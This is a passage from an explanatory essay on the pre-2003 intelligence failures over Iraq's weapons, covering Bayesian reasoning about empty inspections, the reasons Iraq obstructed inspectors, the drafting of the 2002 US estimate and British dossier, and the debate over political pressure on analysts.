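In the earlier example, the analyst who did not know about Iraq's rocket thought there was an 80 per cent chance of a nuclear programme, or odds of 4 to 1. Inspectors now make a round of visits. She thinks they have a 30 per cent chance of finding nothing if there is a programme, and are certain to find nothing if there isn't. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 0.3 divided by 1, or 0.3. These numbers are invented for illustration.

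| | Odds of a programme | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the inspections | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| After one empty round | 1.2 to 1 | About 55% |
| After a second, independent empty round | 0.36 to 1 | About 26% |

A colleague then tells her that Iraq is so good at deception that inspectors would find nothing even if it had a programme. If she accepts this completely, she must replace the 0.3 with 1. The likelihood ratio becomes 1 divided by 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 no matter how many rounds of inspections find nothing.

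The colleague might go further and say that the empty rounds make a programme *more* likely, because they show how well Iraq is hiding it. If an innocent country always yields nothing, this is impossible, and the proof is short. Let *q* be the probability that inspectors find nothing in a guilty country. The probability that they find nothing in an innocent one is 1. Bayes' rule then gives:

new odds = old odds × (*q* / 1) = old odds × *q*

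Because *q* is a probability, it can't be greater than 1, so the new odds of guilt can't be higher than the old ones. If *q* is exactly 1, which means that inspectors have no chance of catching a guilty country, the odds stay the same; otherwise they fall.

The analyst can also check her reasoning before the inspectors set out. On her figures, they have a 56 per cent chance of finding something (80 per cent times 70 per cent), which would make her certain of a programme, and a 44 per cent chance of finding nothing, which would lower her estimate to about 55 per cent. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, is 80 per cent, her starting estimate. If one result would raise her estimate, the other must lower it. Officials who would have treated a hidden centrifuge as proof of a programme, and who thought the inspectors had any chance of finding one, should therefore have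 counted an empty search as evidence against a programme.

The proof assumes that inspectors never find anything suspicious in innocent countries, but sometimes they do. Suppose they would find nothing suspicious in 70 per cent of innocent countries, because the others have old shells or have made odd purchases. Suppose also that guilty governments clean up so thoroughly that inspectors would find nothing suspicious in 90 per cent of guilty countries. Finding nothing suspicious then has a likelihood ratio of 90 divided by 70, or about 1.3, and raises an 80 per cent estimate of guilt to 84 per cent. Analysts would need evidence that guilty countries look cleaner than innocent ones before reasoning this way. Inspectors in Iraq also kept finding empty munitions and old papers, so Iraq did not look clean.

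### How far the estimate should have fallen

The agencies' defenders can accept this arithmetic and still dispute the figure of 0.3. Iraq built its secret nuclear programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting it, and UNSCOM needed four years to expose the old biological programme. Blix told the Council that almost all the weapons destroyed before 1998 were ones Iraq had declared. The inspectors of 2003 also missed the centrifuge drawings that Mahdi Obeidi had hidden from their predecessors.

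This record is a good reason to choose a number higher than 0.3. But in the 1980s the IAEA could visit only the sites that Iraq declared, while in 2003 inspectors could go anywhere without notice. A nuclear programme also needs uranium, machines and trained people, and the IAEA had checked all three. If the analyst raises the 0.3 to 0.6, one round of inspections that finds nothing lowers her estimate from 80 to 71 per cent, and a second, independent round lowers it to 59. Her estimate would stay at 80 only if she believed the inspectors had no chance of finding a programme.

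The second round may not be independent of the first, however. A hiding place that defeated the inspectors' methods once would probably defeat them again. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that any programme is hidden so well that these methods can never find it, and that otherwise each round has a 12.5 per cent chance of missing it. The first round then still finds nothing 30 per cent of the time, and the estimate falls to 55 per cent as before. But a second round that finds nothing lowers it only to 46 per cent, instead of 26. More rounds can never bring it below 44 per cent, because they cannot rule out a programme hidden that well.

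Small stocks are also much easier to hide than factories. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* describes biological agents as particularly easy to conceal. It also cites Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first head, who argued that Iraq had stopped producing chemical agents because they spoiled too quickly to be worth storing, and planned to resume only if war came. Under such a plan, there might be no stockpile to find. If inspectors would miss a few containers of anthrax 90 per cent of the time, a round of inspections that found nothing would only lower the estimated probability that Iraq had them from 80 to 78 per cent.

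An analyst in March 2003 could have gone on suspecting, as Blix did, that Iraq had hidden a small stock of anthrax. But the agencies had claimed that Iraq had active programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Inspectors were much more likely to find work on that scale than a small stock, so their failure to find any should have lowered the analyst's confidence in the programmes much more. An early nuclear project with only designs and a few test machines would have been harder to find than a working enrichment plant.

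The agencies would have learned less and less from more visits of the same kind, but with new methods they might have found what they had missed with the old ones. By March 2003 UNMOVIC was expecting German drones and a Russian aircraft with night vision, and it wanted to make random checks of trucks on the roads. Blix thought the main remaining tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years. Both agencies also planned to interview Iraqi scientists abroad, where it would be harder for the regime to listen in. By the time the UN withdrew its staff, the IAEA had settled where to hold its interviews, whom to invite and how to guarantee asylum.

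## Explaining why Iraq behaved as if it had weapons

On 13 February 2004, the FBI agent George Piro told Saddam Hussein that most innocent people accept a full examination of the charges against them and complain about their treatment afterwards. According to the FBI (2004) interview notes, Saddam replied that this was "not a question" but a dialogue. He then asked whether Americans would let Iraqis search the White House for banned weapons.

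Piro assumed that a country without weapons would rarely obstruct inspectors. Suppose an analyst starts with a one-in-three chance that Iraq has weapons, and thinks an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Seeing Iraq obstruct them raises her estimate to 83 per cent if she thinks an unarmed Iraq would do so 10 per cent of the time, but only to 44 per cent if she thinks it would do so 60 per cent of the time. After the war, investigators learned a good deal about why Iraq had obstructed inspectors when it had no weapons.

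### The secret destruction of 1991

The Iraq Survey Group's complete report, the *Duelfer Report* (Duelfer, 2004), gives the fullest account. In the spring of 1991 Iraq declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons and hid its nuclear and biological programmes. Saddam expected sanctions to last three years at most. But the first inspections, in June and July, were much more thorough than his officials had expected, and a large foreign army was still nearby. In July Saddam ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamil to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons without telling the UN.

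Saddam wanted to end sanctions by arguing that Iraq had complied, without giving up everything. Iraq kept some production equipment that could pass as civilian and still admitted nothing about biological weapons. His secretary wrote that Saddam told scientists to "preserve plans in their minds".

Iraq did not properly document the destruction of its weapons. When it later said they were gone, it could not prove it, and inspectors could not tell whether a missing shell had been destroyed or hidden. Amir al-Sa'adi, Saddam's scientific adviser, thought the decision had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait.

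Saddam admitted to Piro that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. He said Iraq had wanted to avoid paying the inspectors' expenses, and he denied that it had hidden the weapons. But the Survey Group's evidence shows that Iraqi units had hidden missiles, warheads and enrichment equipment from the inspectors. Piro's comparison with an innocent person therefore fits Iraq badly, because although Iraq no longer had the weapons, it had lied about them and destroyed the evidence that could have cleared it.

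### What the witnesses had to gain

Saddam gave his most important orders aloud, and investigators never found his government's policy files on security, which officials may have burned. The Survey Group therefore relied heavily on prisoners' testimony. Many prisoners feared prosecution, and they could agree on their stories in the camp. Interrogators noticed that they tended to blame people who were dead or had fled. Several blamed Kamil, who had died in 1996, for the deceptions of 1991.

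The investigators could check some of this testimony against about 36 million pages of captured papers, of which they had examined roughly a third. Tariq Aziz, a deputy prime minister, and Taha Yasin Ramadan, a vice-president, both said they had favoured more cooperation with the UN, a claim that prisoners facing trial would want to make. Saddam had little to gain from cooperating with his interrogators except a chance to shape how history would remember him.

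The Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006) drew on dozens of interviews and thousands of Iraqi documents. It was a study of the war for the American military, so its evidence is strongest on how Saddam prepared for an invasion.

### Keeping Iran guessing

Iraq had used 101,000 chemical munitions in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and senior Iraqis believed these had saved the country. They also thought their chemical and biological weapons had helped deter the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991. According to Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group, Saddam explained that to deter Iran he had deliberately left it unclear whether Iraq still had such weapons. Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid said Saddam had not wanted to look weak.

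According to FBI notes of a conversation on 11 June 2004, Saddam told Piro that he had kept inspectors out mainly because they would have shown Iran where Iraq was vulnerable. He pointed to his arm and said that a blow to the wrist or elbow does more damage than a blow to the forearm. His account supports a narrower explanation than bluffing, since a country with a weak army might want to hide its vulnerabilities without wanting anyone to believe that it had nerve gas.

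Piro also asked about a June 2000 speech in which Saddam had said that Iraq could not give up its weapons while its neighbours kept theirs. Saddam replied that he had wanted Iraq to look strong to its enemies, but had also wanted to show that it had complied with the UN. In a later public summary, the FBI made a stronger claim than the one in the notes, stating that he had misled the world into believing he had the weapons because he feared another Iranian invasion.

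There are other reasons to doubt that Iraq was deliberately bluffing. Iraqi officials kept telling the UN that they had no weapons of mass destruction. Between 1998 and 2003 Iraq's leaders saw Iran as a long-term danger but thought the immediate risk of invasion was low. A former minister said Saddam was too proud to admit publicly that his weapons programme was ineffective, but had never talked openly about bluffing. Fear of Iran probably did make Saddam resist inspections. But the evidence that he wanted Iran to believe in a hidden arsenal comes mostly from a few colleagues' impressions and from what he said in prison, and he had an interest in being remembered as the defender of the Arabs against Iran.

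### Hopes of starting again

Many officials heard Saddam say, or inferred, that he would resume the weapons programmes when sanctions ended. This gave Iraq a reason to hide documents and keep its scientists together even when it had no weapons. But investigators found no written plan, and Ja'far Diya' Ja'far, who had run the enrichment programme, never heard Saddam say this explicitly.

Duelfer badly wanted Saddam himself to admit that he had planned to rebuild Iraq's weapons programme, according to emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness, Saddam Hussein* (2009). Piro asked Saddam how Iraq would have dealt with Iran after sanctions, and Saddam answered that he would have sought a security agreement with the United States. When Piro then suggested that Iraq would have needed to rebuild its weapons programme, Saddam replied that Iraq would have done what was necessary. That answer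 is compatible with a plan to rebuild, but Piro had suggested the idea to him.

Duelfer also argued that the lack of documents recording Saddam's decisions was "not meaningful one way or the other", because Saddam did not govern through documents. His argument is largely right, but it resembles the reasoning that misled analysts before the war. If a written plan would have been evidence of Saddam's intentions, the failure to find one should be at least slight evidence against them.

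### The cheater's dilemma

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that Iraq's past lies had trapped it. In this account, the government would stay under sanctions if it kept denying everything, but it had little hope of ending them by revealing more, because each new admission proved that an earlier declaration had been false.

The choice can be written as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability that a full confession ends the sanctions, *B* the benefit to the regime if they end, and *C* the cost of confessing, such as humiliation and more demanding inspections. Confessing is worthwhile only if

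*p* × *B* > *C*

If Iraq's leaders thought a confession had a 5 per cent chance of ending the sanctions, confessing would make sense only if the benefit of ending them was more than twenty times the harm the confession would do to the leaders.

Iraq's conduct fits this well. In 1995 Aziz told Rolf Ekeus, the chief UN inspector, that Iraq would "satisfy" him on biological weapons if he reported favourably on missiles and chemical weapons that June. Ekeus's report was positive enough, and Aziz made a partial admission. Kamil's defection that August then forced Iraq to admit much more, which embarrassed the governments that had supported Iraq. By 1996 it was also clear that the United States could block any lifting of the sanctions.

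When inspectors brought up the traces of VX nerve agent in 1998, Iraq's leaders apparently decided they would never satisfy the inspectors. They said that if they had to have sanctions, they would rather have them without inspectors.

Braut-Hegghammer's account also relies less on what prisoners said. A summary of her talk at the University of Oxford describes new primary sources on how Iraqi officials argued over what to disclose or deny. Her explanation accounts for Iraq's late, partial admissions better than the theory that Iraq was bluffing to deter Iran, because a government keeping up a bluff had no reason to make them. But it does not fully explain why Iraq was still slow to cooperate in the winter of 2002, when refusing meant an invasion.

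### Guarding Saddam

UN inspectors in the 1990s reasonably assumed that only Saddam would give orders about hiding weapons, so they investigated the organisations closest to him. The Special Republican Guard had hidden weapons equipment. But it also protected Saddam, so anyone who learned how it hid equipment might also learn how to find him.

Saddam was extremely afraid of assassination. He said he had used a telephone only twice since 1990, and his guards ran a laboratory to test his food. Even the commander of the Special Republican Guard needed written permission to enter a palace. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis concluded that he feared a coup more than a foreign invasion. He would probably have kept inspectors away from his palaces whether or not he had weapons, so a blocked visit to one was weak evidence that he had them. His fear of being found does not explain false declarations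 or delays at ordinary factories.

### Officials who guessed what Saddam wanted

In August 1995, Saddam ordered his officials to cooperate fully, but they went on acting as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer. She describes this as a *principal-agent problem*, in which the people who carry out an order have different fears and interests from the person who gave it. An Iraqi manager risked brutal punishment if he wrongly opened a door to inspectors, but if he wrongly kept it shut, he could say he had been protecting the state.

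The problem continued in 2002 and 2003. Ramadan, who was then responsible for dealing with the inspectors, said factory managers blocked them because they thought Saddam wanted it, although his policy had changed. Arms industry staff did not believe the policy had changed. Abd al-Tawwab Huwaysh, who ran the industry, recalled that Ramadan had to speak to them for three hours in early 2003 to persuade them.

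Ramadan had to guess too, because he sometimes needed three days to reach Saddam. When the UN demanded permission for reconnaissance flights, which Saddam had ruled out, Ramadan could not reach him and approved the flights on his own authority.

Many senior Iraqis did not know whether the weapons existed. When Saddam told his ruling council in late 2002 that Iraq had none, several members were surprised. The Middle East Forum notes that some captured officials still thought months after the invasion that Iraq might have a hidden capability. Even Saddam seems to have wanted to make sure there were no weapons. According to The Washington Times (2005), Huwaysh told investigators that Saddam had asked him in 2002 whether he was running any programmes that Saddam didn't know about.

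A senior Iraqi informant could therefore have mistakenly believed that Iraq had chemical weapons and told the CIA so. Naji Sabri, the foreign minister, may have done this, if the CIA's records of what he said are accurate.

Kevin Woods and his colleagues on the Iraqi Perspectives Project wrote that most people near Saddam's inner circle knew "everyone was lying to everyone else", in a passage quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *WMD Meets Catch-22*. Officers lied to Saddam about the army's readiness, and scientists exaggerated the merits of their favourite projects. But according to the *Duelfer Report*, none of those projects involved weapons of mass destruction, so the lying does not show that scientists tricked Saddam into believing he had an arsenal.

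### Misjudging Washington

Saddam did not think the Americans would march on Baghdad. He reasoned that they had left Vietnam after losing 58,000 soldiers, while Iraq had lost 51,000 in a single battle with Iran. At worst he expected a bombing campaign like that of 1998, with a few small attacks around Iraq's borders. By late 2002 he had persuaded himself that the United States already had what it wanted, a military presence in the region. Ramadan expected an attack but told interrogators that he "didn't try that hard" to convince Saddam.

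Saddam also greatly overestimated the CIA's ability to spy, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. If he assumed the Americans already knew Iraq had disarmed, their demands would have looked like a pretext, and answering them in full would have seemed pointless. A senior Iraqi contacted a former CIA officer shortly before the invasion, and the officer thought the regime still expected to make a deal.

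Saddam instead told Piro that he had let the inspectors back in to prevent a war and had known four months before it began that it was inevitable. Both accounts could be partly true, since he may have expected bombing rather than an occupation. But he had reason to claim foresight after losing his country, and his generals and ministers mostly remembered him as unconvinced. His confidence helps explain why he made concessions so slowly, though it gave him no reason to hide anything.

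### What an analyst could have seen in 2002

In January 2006, the CIA reviewed its own reasoning in a secret paper, *Misreading Intentions*. The paper criticised CIA analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism", according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research organisation. In a passage quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), the CIA concluded that Iraq's statements had become mostly true by late 1995, and that analysts had spent too little time considering whether its behaviour had changed. The CIA blacked out much of the published version and was writing with hindsight, but several signs of a change were public at the time.

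| What outsiders could see | Why analysts might discount it |
|---|---|
| Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993. | It had refused for two years. |
| It admitted much more about its biological programme in 1995. | Kamil had just defected. |
| It let the UN destroy its main biological plant in 1996. | It had hidden the plant's purpose until the year before. |
| It readmitted inspectors in late 2002 and let them into presidential sites. | American troops were gathering nearby. |
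| It banned work on these weapons by law in February 2003. | The UN had demanded such a law in 1991. |
| It let reconnaissance aircraft fly and began destroying its Al Samud II missiles in early 2003. | The UN had insisted on both. |

Iraq made all these concessions late and under pressure, but a government with no weapons and a long record of lying might have done the same. The concessions themselves were slight evidence that Iraq had no weapons, because a government with an arsenal would have had more to lose by letting inspectors in.

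No analyst could have worked out the whole story in 2002, since even some members of Saddam's ruling council did not know it. But analysts needed only to list the reasons why an Iraq without weapons might obstruct inspectors, and several were well known. Iraq had lied before and saw little prospect of an end to sanctions. It feared Iran, and Saddam feared assassination. Kamil had also said in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its old weapons, which matched Iraq's own claim.

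The analyst could hardly have seen that list and still put the chance that an unarmed Iraq would obstruct inspectors at 10 per cent. An estimate of about 40 to 60 per cent would have been defensible. The obstruction would then have raised her estimate that Iraq had weapons from one in three to between 44 and 54 per cent, instead of 83 per cent.

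## Writing the estimate and testing for political pressure

By September 2002 American intelligence agencies had been arguing about the tubes for almost a year and a half, but had not written a full joint assessment of Iraq's weapons since December 2000. Senator Richard Durbin asked for one on 9 September, and three other Democrats on the Senate intelligence committee sent similar requests over the next eight days. The White House did not ask for one. When Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican, remarked that the president lacked such an estimate, CIA director George Tenet answered that he gave the president intelligence in person six mornings a week.

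### Three weeks of drafting

A senior official told the Senate Intelligence Committee that an estimate usually takes three to six months. The agencies wrote this one in about three weeks. The committee's chairman had sent a letter in July asking for an estimate on covert action that would also cover Iraq's weapons. The agencies might have had longer if the CIA's congressional office had passed that letter to the officer who later ran the project.

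Four national intelligence officers, each responsible for a region or a subject, divided the work. They took much of the text from earlier papers to save time. They circulated a draft on 23 September, held a single all-day meeting with the agencies' analysts on the 25th and sent out a second draft on the 26th. Tenet and the agency heads approved the estimate on 1 October, and it went to the printer that day.

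The officers skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council said such experts would have been "an amen chorus", because nobody had different views. But David Albright was publicly disputing the CIA's account of the tubes that same month. The agencies' joint committee on atomic energy tried several times to arrange a meeting about the tubes but failed.

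Some mistakes came directly from the rush. The estimate said Iraq was rebuilding its chemical industry "primarily" for weapons, but a CIA chemical weapons analyst said she and her colleagues did not believe this. An INR analyst disagreed with the judgment on drones but said he did not join the Air Force's dissent because the process moved so quickly.

Most of the analysts said more time would have changed the wording but not their main conclusions, and both the Senate committee and the WMD Commission accepted this. The analysts are probably right about chemical and biological weapons, on which the agencies largely agreed. This is less certain for the nuclear judgment, because the agencies never had the long technical argument about the tubes that a normal schedule would have allowed.

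### How "most agencies" came to agree

The estimate stated that "most agencies" believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The table shows how the four agencies that analysed every kind of intelligence reached their positions.

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without the tubes? | Was Iraq rebuilding its programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | No | Yes |
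| DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| INR | No | No | No |
| Agencies answering yes | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Most agencies concluded that Iraq had a nuclear programme, but neither argument for that conclusion had majority support. The CIA and the DIA said they would not have reached it without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence and relied on the other purchases and the uranium story, which the CIA and the DIA thought too weak by themselves. A reader who saw only the agencies' conclusions would have thought the case much stronger than any of its parts.

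The estimate also counted the positions of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that interprets satellite pictures. Both sided with the CIA, but neither weighed all the evidence for itself. Counting them turned an even split on the tubes among the other four agencies into a four-to-two majority, with the government's centrifuge specialists in the minority.

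The dissenters were allowed to put their views in the text, and did so. Two analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center later complained that their lower figure for Iraq's chemical stocks had been deliberately left out. The commission rejected the complaint because the centre had passed up several chances to register a dissent through the DIA.

### Confidence labels and buried caveats

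The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and "moderate confidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had low confidence in their judgments about when Saddam would use such weapons. The commission found that the agencies had not explained these labels well.

"High confidence" can mean that a claim is likely or that the evidence for it is good. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can be highly confident that its chance of landing heads is 50 per cent. An analyst with a single shaky informant may think a claim 80 per cent likely but expect to change her mind as soon as she learns more. By 2002 most analysts thought it very likely that Iraq had chemical weapons, but their evidence was poor, and readers could not tell from the words "high confidence" which of the two was meant.

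The estimate contained many warnings, but often in places where a busy reader would miss them. It was about 90 pages long, almost twice the average. It did not state until page 13 that analysts knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War, and by then it had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. INR's opinion that the African uranium claims were "highly dubious" appeared in a box about the tubes, some 60 pages from the passage on uranium.

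Other doubts never reached the estimate. It cited Saddam's "personal interest" in the tubes as evidence that they had a nuclear purpose. The basis for this was one report from a foreign intelligence service that he was closely following the purchase. Two CIA officers who were at the meeting where the subject came up disagreed about what the foreign service's officer had said.

### What the public White Paper left out

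On 4 October the CIA published an unclassified White Paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. Work on it had begun in May, after White House officials asked for a public paper. In September the staff decided the draft's summary was weak and replaced it with a declassified version of the estimate's key judgments.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes | "Most agencies" see compelling evidence of a nuclear purpose. The Energy Department, by name, thinks the tubes probably are not part of the programme. | "Most intelligence specialists" think the tubes are for centrifuges, but "some" think they are probably for conventional weapons. |
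| Chemical stocks | "Although we have little specific information", Saddam probably has 100 to 500 metric tons. | Saddam "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons". |
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has some" agents and could deliver them by bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives. | "Iraq has some" agents and could deliver them in these ways, "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland". |
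| Drones | One is probably meant to deliver biological agents. The Air Force disagrees in a footnote. | "Most analysts" believe this. The footnote is gone. |

The officer in charge told his staff to avoid the word "we" because he did not know whether the paper would come out in the agencies' name. He called the change purely stylistic and thought the heading "Key Judgments" showed that these were opinions. But the agencies used "we" only once in a similar paper they published in 1998, and still expressed doubt with words such as "probably" and "apparently".

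The officers gave another reason for not naming the agencies that disagreed about the tubes. They said that if Iraq learned American experts believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use that explanation as a cover story. Withholding the names protected very little, since Iraq was already saying the tubes were for rockets and newspapers had reported the dispute.

The addition about the American homeland is the hardest change to defend. In the classified version, the agencies had written that Iraq might attempt attacks there if Saddam thought his regime was about to fall, or possibly for revenge. The White Paper left out the section on when Saddam would use his weapons, partly because of low confidence in it, but still mentioned attacks on the homeland without the condition. The CIA thought Iraq was unlikely to start such an attack in the foreseeable future, but released that view only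 after senators pressed for it.

Some of the White Paper's certainty was already in the secret estimate. Both documents stated flatly that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", and CIA analysts later said they would have preferred "we judge" in front of it. Most readers outside government could not compare the two until July 2003, when the White House released parts of the estimate. The Parliament of Australia later reprinted those parts and marked the words missing from the White Paper.

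### The president's briefs and the one-page summary

Articles in the President's Daily Brief were short and had attention-grabbing headlines, so they had even less room to express doubt. The commission found that some relied on a known fabricator months after the DIA had warned about him. Others attributed a claim to several sources when it rested mostly on one. A question from one official could also lead to more articles, which made the subject look more important to the other recipients.

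Repetition can mislead even a careful reader. Suppose an official thinks there is a one-in-three chance that Iraq has mobile germ-weapons labs, and an informant is twice as likely to report them if they exist as if they do not. After the informant's report, the official's estimate should rise to 50 per cent. If he instead reads five articles based on that report and mistakes them for five independent sources, he will double the odds five times and end up at 94 per cent.

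The president also received a one-page summary of the estimate. According to a 2006 article by Murray Waas in *National Journal*, it included the view of INR and the Energy Department that the tubes were for conventional weapons. If this is right, President Bush had information about the tubes dispute that the public did not get from the White Paper.

### The British dossier and the 45 minutes

Tony Blair's government published its own dossier on 24 September, a week before the Americans finished their estimate. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which normally wrote only for ministers and officials, took responsibility for the text. The British were more careful than the Americans about the aluminium tubes, writing that there was "no definitive intelligence" that Iraq wanted them for a nuclear programme.

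The dossier was much less careful with a report that Iraq could have some chemical or biological weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order. MI6 had received the report a few weeks earlier, through a chain of sources. Analysts thought it referred to short-range battlefield munitions, which soldiers would move from a store to the guns. The dossier left out that explanation, and British newspapers took the claim to mean that missiles could hit British bases in Cyprus. On 28 September President Bush repeated the 45-minute claim in a radio address, attributing it to the British government.

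Lord Butler's committee concluded in 2004 that the Joint Intelligence Committee should not have used the 45-minute report without explaining what it was believed to refer to. The omission had led people to suspect that officials chose the report because it was eye-catching. Butler also found that the dossier's judgments went to, but not beyond, the outer limits of the available intelligence. MI6 withdrew the report later that year.

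Sir John Chilcot's inquiry was harsher about Blair's foreword, which said the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot concluded that it had not, and that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair so. But he found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text. In July 2004 Blair told a committee of MPs that he had believed the stockpiles were there. The inquiry later quoted these remarks and did not dispute that he had believed this. Both inquiries criticised how the government had presented its evidence.

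### Did officials order analysts to change their judgments?

*Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) defines politicization as the manipulation of estimates to reflect what policymakers want. Rovner calls it direct when leaders step in to change particular conclusions, perhaps with promises or threats, and indirect when they only let analysts sense which answer they want.

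There is very little evidence of direct politicization in the judgments on Iraq's weapons. Senator Pat Roberts, who chaired the Senate committee, asked at least nine times that people come forward if they had been pressured. His staff asked the analysts whether anyone had pressed them to alter a judgment, and none said yes. The WMD Commission got the same answer, and so, in confidential interviews, did the CIA's ombudsman for politicization.

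Analysts who had changed their judgments under pressure would have had good reason to deny it, and Roberts asked about pressure at one hearing with senior intelligence officials in the room. An INR analyst still said at that hearing that he had been pressured, but about Cuba. A senior State Department official had berated him for proposing changes to a speech and later tried to have him moved to other work. His case shows that officials did sometimes pressure analysts and that an analyst could complain about it, so the lack of a similar complaint about Iraq's weapons is some evidence that analysts were not pressured on that subject.

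Vice President Dick Cheney's visits to the CIA attracted the most suspicion. He went about five to eight times between September 2001 and February 2003. The analysts who briefed him said he listened, asked probing questions and did not push them towards an answer. One CIA manager who attended thought there was "no question" that Cheney and his staff had a point of view.

### Was doubt costly?

Three Democrats on the Senate committee, John Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Durbin, signed its report but disagreed with it about political pressure. They thought it was no coincidence that the errors in the estimate "all broke in one direction". Political pressure would explain that pattern, but so would a shared assumption left over from 1991, so the pattern is little help in deciding between the two explanations.

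The Carnegie Endowment had pointed to five signs of pressure: Cheney's visits, officials' demands for raw intelligence, the speed of the drafting, the number of dissents and a separate intelligence team at the Pentagon. Its president, Jessica Mathews, responded to the Senate's finding by saying, "if it walks like a duck and quacks, it's a duck" (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). Two of these signs are weak evidence of pressure. The deadline followed a request from senators, who wanted the estimate mostly to inform their own vote, and the dissents show that INR, the Energy Department and the Air Force felt able to disagree.

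The testimony of people inside the agencies is better evidence. The national intelligence officer for the Near East described a "zeitgeist" in which analysts increasingly thought war was inevitable. CIA weapons analysts said their managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged judgments that didn't. An Energy Department analyst who attended the meeting on the estimate told the commission that his department "didn't want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear programme. He said nobody had put political pressure on the department.

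The Energy Department's specialists may have been afraid of contradicting the White House, or of being wrong about a bomb just before American troops went in. Either fear would have given them a reason for their answer besides the evidence. A former senior intelligence officer said the department's position had "made sense politically but not substantively". If the department had joined INR, the four agencies that weighed all the evidence would have split evenly on whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

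The commission still found no politicization, even under the CIA's broader definition, which covers officers who shade their work to please policymakers without being asked. It concluded that poor methods and the widespread belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction better explained the errors. In an April 2004 survey, 17 per cent of the CIA's weapons analysts said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views. The figure for all CIA analysts was 23 per cent, so the weapons centre does not seem to have been unusually intolerant of dissent.

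Robert Jervis's counter-evidence is stronger. The intelligence services of countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons, and the White House had no power over their analysts' careers. This is good reason to think that American analysts would have believed Iraq had chemical and biological weapons even without pressure. It is less convincing for the nuclear programme, because the British were more cautious about the tubes. The services had also shared many reports, and President Jacques Chirac of France told Hans Blix that they tended to "intoxicate each other".

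Jervis also compared the weapons judgments with those on terrorism. Officials pushed much harder for evidence that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda than for evidence of weapons. The CIA's ombudsman told the Senate committee that the "hammering" on Iraq was the worst he had seen in 32 years. Of about two dozen people he interviewed about a paper on the subject, roughly half a dozen mentioned pressure from the administration. Pentagon staff who thought the CIA had missed important links attended a meeting where analysts were drafting a paper and objected to its many caveats. The analysts made some changes but kept their main judgments. Jervis argued that if pressure explained the agencies' conclusions, those on terrorism should have moved towards what the administration wanted, but they did not.

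Daniel Nexon, a political scientist, disagreed in *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (Duck of Minerva, 2012). He wrote that officials choose their battles, so a CIA manager might threaten to resign over al-Qaeda, where she thought she could win, but give way on weapons. That is possible, but nobody has identified an analyst who gave way on weapons in this way. A simpler explanation is that the analysts already believed Iraq had the weapons, so they had no reason to resist.

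Officials could still have exerted pressure through their choice of which papers to question. The head of analysis at the CIA said the repeated questioning she knew of concerned terrorism, not weapons. Senator Saxby Chambliss and four other Republicans defended hard questions as a normal part of the job, and some analysts said the questions had led them to information they had missed. But officials who send back only the papers they dislike will catch mistakes only in those papers. The Pentagon staff challenged the CIA's doubts about al-Qaeda with a slide that included the phrase "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Nobody at that level seems to have examined the case for the tubes with the same skepticism.

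The agencies had already believed for years that Iraq had weapons, so the political climate probably did not create that belief. It more plausibly made them overconfident and less inclined to recheck their sources. It may also have decided the Energy Department's vote.

### How officials used the intelligence in public

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told reporters on 26 September 2002 that Iraq had active weapons programmes and that "there isn't any debate about it". The agencies' analysts had met the day before and disagreed about Iraq's nuclear programme. Earlier that month Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs", although Energy Department analysts had been arguing otherwise since April 2001.

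Rice was repeating what the CIA had written, and she may not have known better. The Senate committee found that Tenet himself had not known all the agencies' views on the tubes before September 2002. Claims about terrorism are harder to excuse this way. In December 2001 Cheney said it was "pretty well confirmed" that one of the September 11 hijackers had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague. The agencies never found that report credible.

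In a 2008 report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared officials' statements with the intelligence behind them. It concluded that much of what officials had said about Iraq's weapons matched the agencies' estimates, but that they had often left out disagreements and uncertainty. It found no support for their suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, and it found that statements that Saddam was prepared to give weapons to terrorists contradicted the intelligence. Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* (2008) notes that several specific weapons claims also lacked support at the time.

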